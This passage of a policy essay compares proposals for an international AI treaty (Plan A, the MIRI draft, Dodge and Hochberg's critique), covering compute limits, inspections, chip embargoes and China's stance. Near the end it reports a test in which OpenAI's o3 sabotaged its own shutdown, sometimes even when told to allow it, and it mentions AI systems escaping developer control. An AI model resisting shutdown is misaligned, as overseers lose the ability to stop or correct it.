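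This gives outsiders a good reason to join and requires little sacrifice from the founders. But the low limit is easy to break. An outsider that already owned 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, so an embargo on new chips would come too late. Threats of force might work on a small state but would hardly be credible against Russia or France, which have nuclear weapons. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, coercion could succeed only if very few countries refused to join.

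The draft suggests that Taiwan could consider itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without becoming a party, so Beijing would not have to recognise its government as a partner. Taiwan already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepting international inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

In Plan A, the founders consult other countries from the start and bring most of the major ones into a "Consortium" within a year or two. Members can build AI up to the shared ceiling. Kokotajlo wants them to catch up because he thinks it would be terrible for a few companies or governments to control the most powerful systems. Plan A therefore keeps the restraint club's second promise only above the ceiling.

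Sharing the technology gives other countries less reason to build their own in secret and gives chip suppliers more reason to cooperate. But it also brings more countries close enough to the ceiling to gain from cheating. Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers and considers their membership a nice gesture, since none of them can do much with AI alone. That underrates the Netherlands and South Korea, because the founders need Dutch equipment and South Korean memory chips. Kokotajlo would include every country with a significant part of the chip supply chain.

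China's public position fits Plan A's membership better than it fits MIRI's two-member council. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with technology sharing among its aims. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as an attempt to speed the spread of technology to China and let Beijing write the rules.

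After such statements, Beijing would find it awkward to join a two-member council that denied chips to poorer countries. It might do so anyway, since its complaints are largely about American controls and it would have its own veto. A larger council would be easier to defend, and the MIRI draft allows one, but each new member would also get a veto over inspections.

### The case against any such deal

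Dodge and Hochberg think the United States should reject all AI arms control with China. They don't mention either proposal, but most of their objections apply to both.

Both proposals assume that each government will try to cheat, so they rely on inspectors, satellites and chip counts. Some critics expect China to cheat, arguing that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Even with inspections, the same rules could produce unequal results. An American engineer who discovered a secret project could call a journalist, but a Chinese engineer might have to leave the country first, and asylum would not help one who couldn't get out.

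Detecting a violation may also achieve nothing. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it. Plan A's chip codes would allow a response less damaging than war, but the victim would still have to sacrifice its own new data centres. Scher and colleagues assume that governments alarmed enough to sign an agreement would also enforce it. That may be true when they sign, but it could change under a later president or after several years without incident.

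Another objection is that inspectors can't verify limits on AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack. This would be a serious problem for a ban on military AI, but both proposals restrict the development of new models whatever their purpose. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to control chips and the machines that make them, which would be pointless if nobody could keep track of either.

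The objection applies more strongly to models that already exist. Scher and colleagues admit that checking what a model is doing is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought existing models were too weak to advance superintelligence much. AI now does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so inspectors would also have to monitor how developers use permitted models. Scher and colleagues warn that such monitoring might become impossible.

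Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants limits because it is behind. Kokotajlo agrees that open research would be "a serious concession to China", since it gives up the American lead in methods. He would keep the American lead in compute and bargain for more in return. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, but they consider a race far more dangerous. Neither answer will persuade a government that expects to win the race safely.

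Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger, citing a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow it. They still conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible.

The history of sharing nuclear technology raises a bigger problem for Plan A than for MIRI's proposal. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which began in 1953, some of the civilian nuclear technology and training given to other countries ended up helping weapons programmes. Plan A would publish the methods for building frontier AI and rely on control of compute to prevent their misuse, but nobody could withdraw the methods if that control failed.

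Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, software and talent instead of signing a treaty with it. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs could last five to ten years, though they also describe how easily buyers get round today's rules. Denying China these inputs would not stop an American system from escaping its developers' control. Kokotajlo thinks Beijing is more likely to want a deal once it realises it can't catch up, so denial could help bring about the deal Dodge and Hochberg oppose.
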